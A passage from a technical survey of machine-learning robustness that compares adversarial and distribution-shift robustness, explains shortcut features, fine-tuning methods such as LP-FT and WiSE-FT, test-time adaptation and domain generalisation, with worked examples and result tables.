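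Some damage to training data fits too. Suppose an attacker moves every training image by at most ε but leaves the labels unchanged. Distance is symmetric, so the clean distribution lies within ε of the corrupted one. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) uses this to show that adversarial training on the corrupted data also limits the loss on the clean data.

*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) gives the widest version. It describes a robust method by three choices: a reference distribution, a set of distributions around it, and a rule for choosing from that set. The scheme includes data augmentation, DRO and several methods for unreliable labels, so in principle it covers all three of Tang's conditions.

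### Shortcuts as a common cause

Suppose a model identifies cows by the grass around them, a shortcut feature. The shortcut can fail under distribution shift, when the cow is on a beach, or because an attacker deliberately changes the grass. When Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) wrote *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, the prevailing view among the few papers that considered both problems was that models are vulnerable to attack because they rely on such features.

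*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) proves that fitting wrong labels exactly also makes a model vulnerable to attack, whatever the data distribution. If a model has memorised the label "dog" for one photograph of a cat, an attacker can alter any sufficiently similar cat photograph to match it and get the same wrong label. Random label errors make a model nearly as vulnerable as the worst errors an attacker could plant at the same rate, though the errors in real datasets usually do less harm than random ones.

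### Different sets, and different people choosing from them

The formula has little content until someone specifies the set U, and the sets for shift and attack have hardly anything in common. An attacker who can change each brightness value by at most 2/255 cannot turn a photograph into a sketch. If the limit were loose enough to include sketches, the attacker could also turn an image of a cat into one of a dog, and no classifier could do well on the whole set.

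Robustness to one set of input changes carries over to any other set that the first contains. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that robustness to the worst small perturbation guarantees some robustness to random noise. It finds no such guarantee for most natural shifts, because the distances used to define attacks don't match the way those shifts change an image. Even within a single kind of shift, *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) finds that a model's advantage at one degree can vanish when the shift becomes slightly stronger, and that large pretrained models have the same weakness.

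The sets can also differ in kind. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, needed two distances in one method. One limits how far adversarial noise can move examples, and the other limits how much the examples' relative weights can change, to account for the error from a finite sample.

An attacker picks the distribution that maximizes the loss, so the worst case is a fair forecast of an attack, but not of a natural shift. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) considers the gap between the worst loss in the set of distributions and the loss under the shift that the developer expects. The gap disappears if the expected shift is the worst one in the set, which is what an attacker aims for but would be a coincidence for a natural shift. When there is a gap, part of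 the training effort goes into conditions that will never occur.

Weak supervision fits the formula least well, because Q is the distribution on which the model will be judged and the fault is in the training labels. If an annotator mislabels 10% of a hospital's scans, tomorrow's scans may still come from the same distribution as today's, with the same correct diagnoses. Guarding against the worst possible labels would mean assuming even more mistakes. For errors that training might correct, Hanselle and colleagues therefore point to the opposite rule, which is to choose the most favourable distribution in the set. One such method, label relaxation, allows a range of labels around the annotator's and uses whichever best fits the model's prediction.

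So the formula has a maximum for shift and attack and a minimum for correctable labels. That is a common notation more than a common problem. The minimum also has a danger of its own, because the labels that suit a model best are the ones it already favours. Self-training damaged SAM in much the same way. (Vague prompts are another matter. They are inputs, so a change from boxes to clicks counts as an ordinary shift, although no amount of robustness will settle what an ambiguous click means.)

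The common notation does not produce a common remedy either. Hanselle and colleagues implemented several methods in one training program and compared them on two tasks. The first was to classify small images under 19 kinds of corruption. The second was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, with training on judgements of helpfulness and testing on judgements of harmlessness. On the images, perturbing each input in its worst direction, much as adversarial training does, gave the lowest error, 19.5% against 25.1% for ordinary training. On the chatbot answers, adding random noise gave the lowest error, 38.8% against 49.0% for ordinary training.

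Choosing the method on unshifted validation data gave errors of 24.4% and 48.0%, barely better than ordinary training, so a developer with only such data would have missed both gains. Combinations of methods often beat the best single method, but the best combination depended on the corruption and the measure of success.

### A worked example with two features

Shortcuts look like the stronger link between shift and attack because they concern a cause. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) analyses shortcuts in a model simple enough to work through by hand.

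Each example has a label, +1 or −1, and two features, a core feature and a shortcut. If the label is whether a bird is a waterbird, for instance, the core feature could be the bird's shape and the shortcut the background behind it. Both features follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The core feature is centred at distance 1 from zero, always on the label's side. The shortcut is centred at distance 2, which makes it easier to read, but it is on the label's side in only 95% of the training examples. Separability is the squared distance divided by the variance, which gives m₁ = 1 for the core feature and m₂ = 4 for the shortcut.

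A linear classifier adds the two features with some weights and predicts the sign of the sum. Let τ be the weight it gives the shortcut, on a scale where 0 ignores the shortcut and 1 trusts it as fully as the core feature. Its accuracy is

Φ( (m₁ ± τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂) ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The sign is plus where the shortcut holds and minus where it fails. With τ = 1, the fraction is 5/√5, or 2.24, where the shortcut holds, and −3/√5, or −1.34, where it fails. These give accuracies of 98.7% and 9.0%.

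| Weight on the shortcut | Shortcut holds | Shortcut fails | Training data (95% hold) | Balanced data (50% hold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0 (core feature only) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| τ ≈ 0.45 (best on training data) | 98.1% | 28.0% | 94.6% | 63.0% |
| τ = 1 (equal trust) | 98.7% | 9.0% | 94.2% | 53.9% |

The equal-trust classifier scores 10 points higher than the core-only classifier on the training distribution but 30 points lower on balanced data. More training examples would not help, because even the best classifier for the training distribution relies on the shortcut.

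If there is no shift but an attacker can move each feature by up to 0.5, the core-only classifier's accuracy drops from 84.1% to 69.1%, because the attacker can remove half of its only signal. The classifier that weights the core feature and the shortcut equally drops only from 94.2% to 89.5%. The shortcut makes this classifier fail under shift, but it helps here because the attacker has to overcome a much stronger combined signal. Relying on shortcuts can therefore reduce robustness to shift while increasing robustness to attack.

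### When adversarial training favours the shortcut

Moayeri and colleagues explained why adversarial training can increase reliance on a shortcut. An attack of size ε can increase the error of a linear predictor with weight vector θ by ε‖θ‖, where the norm ‖θ‖ depends on how the attack is limited. It is the square root of the sum of the squared weights if the limit applies to the overall length of the change (an ℓ₂ attack), and the sum of the weights' absolute values if the limit applies to each feature separately (an ℓ∞ attack, like the pixel attacks on CLIP).

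When the core feature and the shortcut are almost identical in the training data, a predictor can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or 0.5 on each. Under an ℓ₂ attack of size ε, splitting the weight reduces the largest possible change in the prediction from ε to about 0.71ε, because the attacker has to divide the perturbation between two features. Adversarial training therefore favors using the shortcut. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the change is ε either way, so splitting the weight gives no advantage. But if the shortcut varies on a scale three times as large, the predictor can rely on it alone with a weight of one third, which reduces the change to ε/3.

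Wang, Pan and Wang found that adversarial perturbation can also reduce reliance on a shortcut. They trained a classifier, perturbed the training data against it, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. When the shortcut was easier to detect than the core feature and nearly always held, both ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ perturbation could make the second classifier worse on balanced data. ℓ∞ perturbation improved it when the shortcut was only moderately reliable or when the core feature was easier to detect. ℓ₂ perturbation gave no consistent improvement.

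A comparison of averages shows roughly why. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the distances of the two features from zero, and let the shortcut hold in a share ζ of the training data. On average, the core feature lies μ₁ on the label's side, while the shortcut lies only (2ζ − 1)μ₂ on that side, because the exceptions count against it. An ℓ∞ attack subtracts ε from both. The shortcut loses the larger share of its signal if

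μ₁ > (2ζ − 1)μ₂.

In the example above, the core feature averages 1 and the shortcut averages 1.8. An attack that subtracts 0.5 from each removes half of the core signal but only 28% of the shortcut's, so training on the perturbed data favours the shortcut. If the shortcut held in only 60% of the training data, its average would be 0.4 and the attack would wipe it out, so training would favour the core feature.

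Wang, Pan and Wang confirmed their calculations only on synthetic data. The pattern held when they perturbed the data at every training step, as real adversarial training does. They acknowledge that separability is hard to measure in real images. For now, a developer cannot use the theory to tell whether adversarial fine-tuning will help or harm a particular model under shift.

### The trade-off in real models

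Moayeri and colleagues tested their theory on twenty adversarially trained ResNets. These models are less accurate than ordinary ones on standard ImageNet images, so the researchers measured how much of that accuracy each model kept under shift. All the models kept about the same share under blur, noise and similar corruptions, which leave the relation between object and background intact. On ObjectNet, whose unusual backgrounds break that relation, the adversarially trained models kept a smaller share than ordinary ones.

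Tests with swapped backgrounds gave similar results. In one dataset of birds pictured on land or water, 95% of the training images show the expected background. When the background was wrong, all ten models trained against ℓ₂ attacks, and six of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks, lost more accuracy than an ordinary model. Separately, the team tinted CIFAR-10 images so that colour was a clue to the class. The stronger this artificial shortcut was, the better the model withstood attack, as long as the test images kept the tint.

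Larger comparisons from the same period also treat the two kinds of robustness as separate. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) examined 55 ImageNet models and reported a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness within each architecture. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) found that models with fewer errors under attack also had fewer errors under natural shift, but that accuracy on unshifted data fully explained the correlation. Errors under attack, however, correlated closely with errors under synthetic corruption. This fits the argument about sets, since mild noise lies near the attacker's set and a new domain does not.

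Foundation models seem to follow the same pattern. Xing and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning lowered CLIP's accuracy on two natural shifts. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) later compared 22 vision-language models, including six versions of CLIP fine-tuned with FARE or TeCoA. These versions scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on photographs of objects with a misleading word attached, both below standard CLIP. The groups contained different numbers of models, so the size of the difference is less certain than in Xing's like-for-like comparison.

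The photographs with misleading words exploit CLIP's tendency to treat text in an image as a clue to the object, which is a natural shortcut to learn from the web. Sticking the word "dog" on a cat is an attack, though one outside the threat model of tiny pixel changes. Training against tiny pixel changes gave no protection against it, so even "malicious attack" may be too broad to count as one problem.

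The trade-off may not be permanent. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that, in adversarially fine-tuned vision-language models, robustness to attack and clean accuracy depend partly on layers at different depths. R-Adapt, a method built on this finding, kept most of the original models' clean accuracy while reaching the highest robustness to attack across 18 benchmarks. However, a model can keep its clean accuracy while relying more on shortcuts.

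Evidence on language models is limited. Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, applied two methods that clean up or rewrite a prompt before the model answers it. They tested whether changes in accuracy on adversarial text correlated with changes on unfamiliar text (product reviews and medical diagnoses). The correlation was roughly zero for Llama 2 7B, negative for Llama 2 13B, and positive for Mixtral 8x7B.

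Much of the negative result comes from one remedy, which cut the larger Llama's accuracy on one adversarial benchmark from 77.4% to 58.3% but raised its accuracy on product reviews from 75.7% to 80.5%. Each correlation is based on three or four versions of the prompt and two benchmarks of each type, and one of those benchmarks has only 100 examples. The researchers also had to assume that the reviews and diagnoses were unfamiliar to the models. They call the conclusion "not definite", and all three models date from 2023. The study is a reason to doubt any universal rule, but it can't establish the relation for a given model, let alone for current ones.

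### Attacks on shifted data

The comparisons so far have treated shift and attack separately. A deployed model can face both at once, and its protection against attack may not hold in a new domain.

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained ResNet-50 models on several domains and tested them on one they had not seen. PACS consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, TerraIncognita of pictures from wildlife cameras in different places, and Camelyon17 of tissue slides from different hospitals. These are the accuracies after adversarial training, with an attack limit of 2/255:

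| Dataset | Known domains, clean | Known domains, attacked | New domain, clean | New domain, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.8% | 76.0% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| TerraIncognita | 71.6% | 52.9% | 27.5% | 4.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.3% | 83.3% | 91.4% | 61.0% |

Models without adversarial training scored below 1% under attack in the new domains, so some of the protection from adversarial training carried over. How much depends heavily on the dataset. Part of each drop in robust accuracy reflects lower clean accuracy. The share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack excludes this effect. That share falls only from 82% to 75% on PACS, but from 74% to 14% on TerraIncognita, where the protection mostly failed to transfer.

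Adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy in the new domain on all three datasets. Without it, accuracy was 80.2%, 44.1% and 93.6%. The loss was about two percentage points for the tissue slides and nearly 17 for the wildlife cameras. Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that differences between hospitals may resemble small pixel changes, in which case the two sets would overlap.

A shift can also change what kind of error an attack causes. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, studied models that draw a box around a person in an image. They designed a printed patch against each of eleven models and added it digitally to the person's body. They counted failures only on images where the model could still find the person behind a plain grey patch of the same size, so that covering part of the body did not by itself count as a successful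 attack. They optimised the patches on everyday photographs and used street scenes taken from a moving vehicle as the shifted images.

A failed model either returns no box or draws a box in the wrong place, sometimes on the patch itself. Four of the eleven models show the range of results:

| Model | Everyday photographs: no box | Everyday photographs: wrong box | Street scenes: no box | Street scenes: wrong box |
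|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B (vision-language model) | 56.7% | 1.0% | 4.6% | 30.8% |
| GDINO-Tiny (detector that takes text prompts) | 49.4% | 14.2% | 8.8% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (vision-language model) | 0.0% | 20.1% | 0.0% | 39.7% |
| YOLO11s (detector with fixed classes) | 72.8% | 5.5% | 81.5% | 4.6% |

For GDINO-Tiny, the total failure rate fell only from 63.6% to 62.1%, but most failures changed from no box to a wrong box. InternVL3-2B failed less often on street scenes but drew far more wrong boxes. This matters in a vehicle or a robot because a program can detect a missing box and respond cautiously, whereas a wrong box may look just like a correct one.

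The type of failure did not change for every model. The three detectors with fixed classes still failed mostly by returning no box. The failure rate also changed for some models. It doubled for Qwen3-VL-2B and fell from 55.2% to 15.4% for PaliGemma 2, another vision-language model. A lower rate on street scenes does not necessarily mean a more robust model, because a patch optimised on other photographs may work less well there. InternVL3-2B found people in so few street scenes that its figures come from only 305 of the 999 images. Liang and colleagues also never printed the patches or photographed anyone wearing them. Even so, the change in the type of failure would not have shown up in an attack on familiar images or in a street test without an attack.

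### How much of the premise survives

Robustness to attack and robustness to shift are one problem in the limited sense that both require low loss on distributions other than the training distribution. This overlap is useful in practice when the shift consists of small, noise-like changes. New backgrounds, styles or places involve a different set of distributions from attacks, and training for one set can make a model worse on the other. Shortcuts matter to both problems, but removing a shortcut can help under shift and make a model easier to attack, so their shared role is no reason to expect a single fix.

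Weak supervision is better understood as a separate problem that can make models more vulnerable to distribution shift and attacks. For instance, a model that memorises wrong labels can become easier to attack. On this view, a universal remedy could still exist, but it would have to solve several problems at once, and success on one would be poor evidence of success on the others.

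## How fine-tuning loses robustness that pretraining gave

Fine-tuning usually improves a foundation model on the developer's task, but it can make the model worse at nearly the same task on slightly different data. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) measured both effects on a large CLIP model. Fine-tuning on ImageNet raised the model's ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2% but lowered its average accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet from 73.4% to 68.6%.

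The training loss doesn't penalize a drop in robustness, because it measures only errors on the developer's examples. A large network can fit those examples with many different weights, some of which work much better than others on unfamiliar data.

### Feature distortion

A fine-tuned classifier has a pretrained encoder, which turns an input into a list of features, and an output layer (or "head"), which turns the features into a score for each class. A new task usually needs a new head, which starts with random weights or zeros. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the encoder and trains only the head.

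At the start of full fine-tuning, the untrained head makes large errors on almost every input. Training reduces these errors by changing the head and the encoder at the same time. The encoder therefore changes to compensate for faults in the head, but only for the kinds of input in the training data.

The mathematics is simplest for a linear model, which multiplies an input x by a feature matrix B and then by a head v. For a training example with the correct output y, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

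2(vᵀBx − y) v xᵀ.

If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input x, then xᵀu = 0, so no update changes Bu. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features only along directions that occur in the training data, an effect Kumar and colleagues call feature distortion.

A made-up example shows how full fine-tuning can lose robustness. The inputs are pairs of numbers, and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The pretrained encoder computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so a head of v = 2 gives the correct output for every input. In all the training examples, however, x₂ is 0. Linear probing still finds v = 2. Full fine-tuning from v = 0 increases v and b₁ together until their product is 2, which happens at v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60, while b₂ remains 1. The model then fits the training data perfectly, but for the input (0, 1) it returns about 1.25 instead of 2.

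A lower learning rate would not help, because these figures are already for infinitely small steps. Stopping early would not help either, because v rises from 0 to 1.25 and never reaches 2.

### Training the output layer first

The remedy that Kumar and colleagues studied is to run linear probing first and then fine-tune everything (LP-FT). In the example, v is already 2 when the second stage begins, so there is no error left to correct and the encoder doesn't move. They tested real networks on six tasks and ten shifted datasets:

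| Method | Average accuracy, familiar data | Average accuracy, shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning beat linear probing on only two of the shifted datasets, both of them close remakes of the original test set. Overfitting does not explain why it failed to do so on the others, since even when the researchers used the shifted test data to choose when to stop training, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3% accuracy, against 67.1% for linear probing.

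They also measured how far the features moved on one of the tasks. The features of familiar images moved about 13% further than those of shifted images. The theory predicts this direction, but the difference was much smaller than in the linear model. With LP-FT, both moved roughly 20 times less.

An untrained head can't fully explain the loss of robustness, though. Wortsman and colleagues built CLIP's starting head from its text embeddings of the class names, so the model already classified about three quarters of ImageNet images correctly before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning still lowered its accuracy on shifted data by nearly five points.

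### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman and colleagues proposed a repair that comes after fine-tuning. Let θ₀ be the weights of the pretrained model and θ₁ those of the fine-tuned one. Their method, WiSE-FT, uses the weights

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

where α is between 0 and 1. If fine-tuning moved one weight from 0.20 to 0.60, then α = 0.5 sets it to 0.40 and α = 0.25 sets it to 0.30. The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run than the original.

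| CLIP model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted versions |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot (α = 0) | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned (α = 1) | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| WiSE-FT, best α for each column | 87.1% | 77.4% |

The average of the two models beat both of them on both measures. Finding the best α for shifted data requires labelled examples of the shift, which are seldom available. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy is risky, because similar scores can hide large differences in robustness. Models fine-tuned with two different learning rates were 0.3 points apart on ImageNet but differed by as much as 8 points under shift. Wortsman and colleagues therefore recommend α = 0.5 as a default, which here is at most half a point worse than the best choice. A developer who must preserve accuracy on the target task can use a higher α. On another large image model, α = 0.8 added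 2.2 points under shift and kept ImageNet accuracy within 0.2 points of the fine-tuned model's.

It is surprising that averaging the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models works, because the average of two networks trained from different random weights is usually no better than guessing. Here the fine-tuned model started from the pretrained one, and error seems to stay low all along the straight line between their weights. The two models also complement each other. In a simpler version where only the head changed, the pretrained model was more confident on most shifted data and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, so the average tended to follow the better model in each case.

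### What later work confirmed and overturned

The finding that fine-tuning reduces robustness has held up, and several recent papers start from it. One of them, *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025), reports that plain fine-tuning severely degrades CLIP's performance on shifted data and on other zero-shot tasks. Its method tries to prevent this by preserving the geometric arrangement of the embeddings.

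LP-FT has performed worse. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a CLIP model on one style of DomainNet image and tested it on the other styles. It also used iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs, and tested on photographs from cameras in new places. The iWildCam score is macro-F1, which accounts for both missed animals and false alarms and weights rare and common species equally.

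| Method | DomainNet, new styles (accuracy) | iWildCam, new places (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 70.1 | 12.7 |
| Linear probing | 62.4 | 24.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 61.5 | 36.4 |
| LP-FT | 60.0 | 31.8 |
| LoRA | 69.0 | 35.9 |
| GMixout (their method) | 72.6 | 38.4 |

LP-FT did worse than plain fine-tuning on both. In 2022 it had raised accuracy on DomainNet from 55.5% to 80.7%, but with a different network and only about 20,000 training images. CLIP's text encoder can also supply a reasonable head from the start, so there is less for the first stage of LP-FT to improve.

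*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that linear probing before full fine-tuning (LP-FT) protects pretrained features. In its setting, pretraining has taught a small network all the features a task needs except one. Linear probing then gives the known features the wrong output weights, because they have to compensate for the missing one. When full fine-tuning begins to learn the missing feature, those weights must change again, and the encoder changes with them. In a simulation with 20 known features, LP-FT delayed the distortion but ended with about as much as full fine-tuning. The 2022 proof in favour of LP-FT avoided this problem by assuming perfect pretrained features.

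In the simulation, two alternatives learned the new feature while preserving the known ones. One trains the head much faster than the encoder throughout training, and the other adds a penalty for moving the encoder's weights away from their pretrained values. Both needed more passes through the data. The theory covers only two-layer networks on idealised data, so it explains how LP-FT can fail but not how often it does.

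WiSE-FT has done better, although its gains vary. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a separate model on each of eight shifted versions of ImageNet and tested it on the other seven. For a model pretrained on ImageNet, average accuracy on the other versions rose by 1.3 points with plain fine-tuning, 2.3 with LP-FT and 3.6 with WiSE-FT. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), which used a small CLIP model, WiSE-FT beat plain fine-tuning by only 1.5 points on shifted data and scored 4.7 points lower on ImageNet. It barely improved accuracy under attack, which was 9.0% compared with 8.8% for the original CLIP.

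*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) extends the method to language models. Averaging the weights from an early and a late stage of fine-tuning kept the late model's accuracy on mathematics problems and preserved more of the early model's variety of answers. This result does not measure performance under distribution shift.

Contrary to the hopes of 2021, pretraining on more data can leave a model less robust after fine-tuning. Hwang and colleagues found that models pretrained on LAION-2B, a set of two billion image-text pairs, were the most robust on average before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on a small dataset, they were less robust than models pretrained on far less data. Robustness also collapsed in models pretrained on 400 million pairs, but not in those pretrained on 100 million or those trained on ordinary labels. Linear probing worked best for the LAION-2B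 models.

### When pretraining did not cover the domain

Most of these remedies keep the model close to its pretrained state, which should help only if the pretrained model was already good at the new domain. Kumar and colleagues explicitly assume this in their theory, which requires features that suit both the familiar and the shifted data. Pretraining can supply such features if it has covered both.

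The results on DomainNet and iWildCam largely support the objection. CLIP already classifies drawings and paintings well before fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning lowered its score on them. It classifies wildlife camera pictures poorly, and full fine-tuning nearly tripled its score there. PACE, a variant of LoRA designed for robustness, scored 10 points higher than full fine-tuning on DomainNet but 4 points lower on iWildCam.

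The objection applies less well to WiSE-FT. Wortsman and colleagues reported that it beat plain fine-tuning by 6.2 points on iWildCam, even though zero-shot CLIP scored below 30% there. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues tested AdamSPD, another method that keeps the weights close to their pretrained values. It beat full fine-tuning by 5.6 points on DomainNet but scored 0.3 points lower on iWildCam. They used a smaller CLIP model, whose pretraining may have helped less.

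An older technique, Mixout, randomly resets some of the weights to their pretrained values during training. The researchers' own method, GMixout, offers a compromise by resetting them to a running average of the weights so far, so the reference point moves as the model adapts. GMixout had the best score on both datasets, but when the average moved too slowly on iWildCam, accuracy fell on both familiar and new cameras.

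Poor zero-shot accuracy also doesn't mean that the pretrained network has nothing to offer. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) found that a mismatch between pretraining and the new task mainly degrades the final layers of image models, while features from the middle layers hold up better. A developer can at least check zero-shot accuracy before deciding how tightly to hold on to the old weights. (A stricter test of the objection, which makes CLIP unlearn certain domains, comes up in the next section.)

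### Adapting the model during use

Fine-tuning needs labelled examples, which a developer rarely has for a shift that nobody foresaw. Test-time adaptation updates the model on the unlabelled inputs it meets in use. The best-known method, *Tent* (2020), minimises the entropy −Σ p_c log p_c of the predicted class probabilities p_c, which is high when the model is undecided. With two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have one of 0.33. The procedure is short:

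1. The model predicts class probabilities for a batch of new images.
2. The program computes the average entropy of those predictions.
3. It adjusts the model slightly to lower that average. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), Tent changes only the scale and shift of the normalisation layers, which keep features within a standard range.
4. The adjusted model goes on to the next batch.

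This works if the model's first guesses are mostly right, since becoming more certain of a correct answer does no harm. But if the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 for a picture of a cat, the update pushes it further towards "dog". The model starts the next batch with a stronger bias, as in the self-training that damaged SAM. Minimizing entropy can lead to total collapse, because a model that answers "dog" with complete certainty every time has an entropy of zero.

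Kim, Hwang and Cho (2026), in *Bridging CLIP with DINO*, examined this failure on heavily corrupted images. CLIP with Tent classified only 25.2% of them correctly, and many of its errors had confidence above 95%. Later methods often skip uncertain images, but that cannot remove high-confidence errors. Kim and colleagues instead average CLIP's predictions with those of a second, frozen image model that never trained on text. They also reward varied predictions within each batch, which prevents the model from assigning every image to the same class. With an added correction for classes the model predicts too often, their method beat the strongest comparable one by 4.8 points.

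Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, compared more than 20 methods under the same conditions and found that harder optimisation was not the main source of the gains. For TPT, which adjusts the text prompt separately for each image, going from 1 update step to 20 raised accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1% but took 15 times as long. Using more altered copies of the image added 3.8 points with a single step, and discarding the copies on which CLIP was least certain contributed about 3 points.

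TPT normally restores the original prompt before each new image. Without this reset, accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and ended near 3%. In *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models*, Modi, Pathak and colleagues (2026) avoid this build-up of errors by leaving CLIP frozen. For each image, they train a small student network on CLIP's internal features, use it, and reset it before the next image.

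No method in Huang and colleagues' comparison was best for every kind of shift:

| Method | What it adapts | Natural shifts | Specialised tasks | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | Nothing | 57.2% | 63.8% | 25.5% |
| TPS | The text embedding of each class | 63.0% | 65.2% | 27.4% |
| OnZeta | An estimate of class frequencies in the stream | 59.9% | 69.4% | 29.4% |
| DeYO | Normalisation layers, on selected images | 57.9% | 64.3% | 35.0% |
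| R-TPT | The text prompt, to resist attacks | 59.6% | 64.0% | 4.5% |

Noise and blur disturb the low-level statistics that normalisation layers control, which is probably why DeYO did best on corrupted images. Methods that gather evidence across many images do better on specialised tasks, such as telling flower species apart. R-TPT, which did well against attacks in an earlier comparison, was far worse on corrupted images than CLIP without adaptation.

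### Resistance to attack after transfer learning

A second round of training can also make a language model easier to attack. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) trained models to detect hate speech, political bias or gender bias in text. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on 600 examples of the target task, and another copy on 12,000 examples of a related task and then on the same 600. They attacked the models by replacing words in the text with near-synonyms.

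The extra training raised the attack success rate in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and task, often while accuracy improved. For example, GPT-2's accuracy on gender bias rose from 76.3% to 79.1% while the attack success rate rose from 39.7% to 47.8%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the loss of robustness.

For the three largest models, the researchers used LoRA, and the results were mixed:

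| Model, with LoRA | Task | Attack success, direct | Attack success, after a related task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Political bias | 59.1% | 51.3% |
| Phi-2 | Hate speech | 39.6% | 43.2% |
| Gemma 2B | Political bias | 67.7% | 58.7% |
| Gemma 2B | Hate speech | 42.6% | 49.9% |

Turbal and colleagues suggest that LoRA may behave differently because it leaves the original weights frozen. Their experiment can't confirm this, because only the largest models used LoRA and the difference might be due to size. They also compared two kinds of fine-tuned model without including an untuned one. The study therefore shows that an extra stage of training can add vulnerability, but it doesn't measure how much resistance came from pretraining. All the models are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

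Adding attacked examples to the training data helped only partly. When BERT, an older language model, learned the three tasks in sequence, the added examples cut one attack's final success rate on the last task from 33.1% to 26.4% but raised it on the first task from 21.6% to 25.3%.

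## Domain generalisation methods and what makes a method universal

A developer who wants a model to work at a new hospital could train it on scans from several other hospitals, hoping that whatever works at all of them will also work at the next. Researchers call this domain generalisation. A domain is a dataset from one place, source or style. Training uses labelled examples from one or more domains and nothing at all from the domain where the model will work. (If the developer also has unlabelled scans from the new hospital, the problem is easier and is called domain adaptation.)

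The standard test of domain generalisation holds out one domain at a time. PACS, for example, contains images in four styles. A researcher trains a model on three styles and tests it on the fourth, repeats this with each style held out in turn, and averages the four accuracies.

Most methods have settings, such as the strength of a penalty, that must be chosen without looking at the hidden domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares three ways to choose them. The first picks the settings that work best on held-out examples from the training domains, which assumes that the new domain resembles them. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and picks the settings that work best on the domain left out, which assumes that the new domain differs from the training domains about as much as they differ from each other. The third uses labelled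 examples from the hidden domain itself, which breaks the rule against looking at it but shows how much better a perfect choice could be.

### Three families and what each assumes

Let L_d(h) be the average loss of a model h in training domain d. Plain training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average of L_d(h) over the training domains. Most alternatives add something to this objective, replace it, or change the data.

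The first family looks for invariant predictors. Its best-known member, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), splits the model into features φ and a classifier w on top of them, and solves

min over φ and w of Σ L_d(w∘φ), where w must be the best classifier for φ in every training domain.

Suppose colour predicts an object's label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in another, while shape predicts it 75% of the time in both. Standard training will rely heavily on colour. But a classifier based on colour should be 90% confident in one domain and 80% in the other, so no single one is best in both. A classifier based on shape should be 75% confident in both, so IRM's constraint allows shape and rules out colour. If colour predicts the label only 10% of the time in a new domain, a classifier that uses colour will score 10% there, while one that uses shape will still score 75%.

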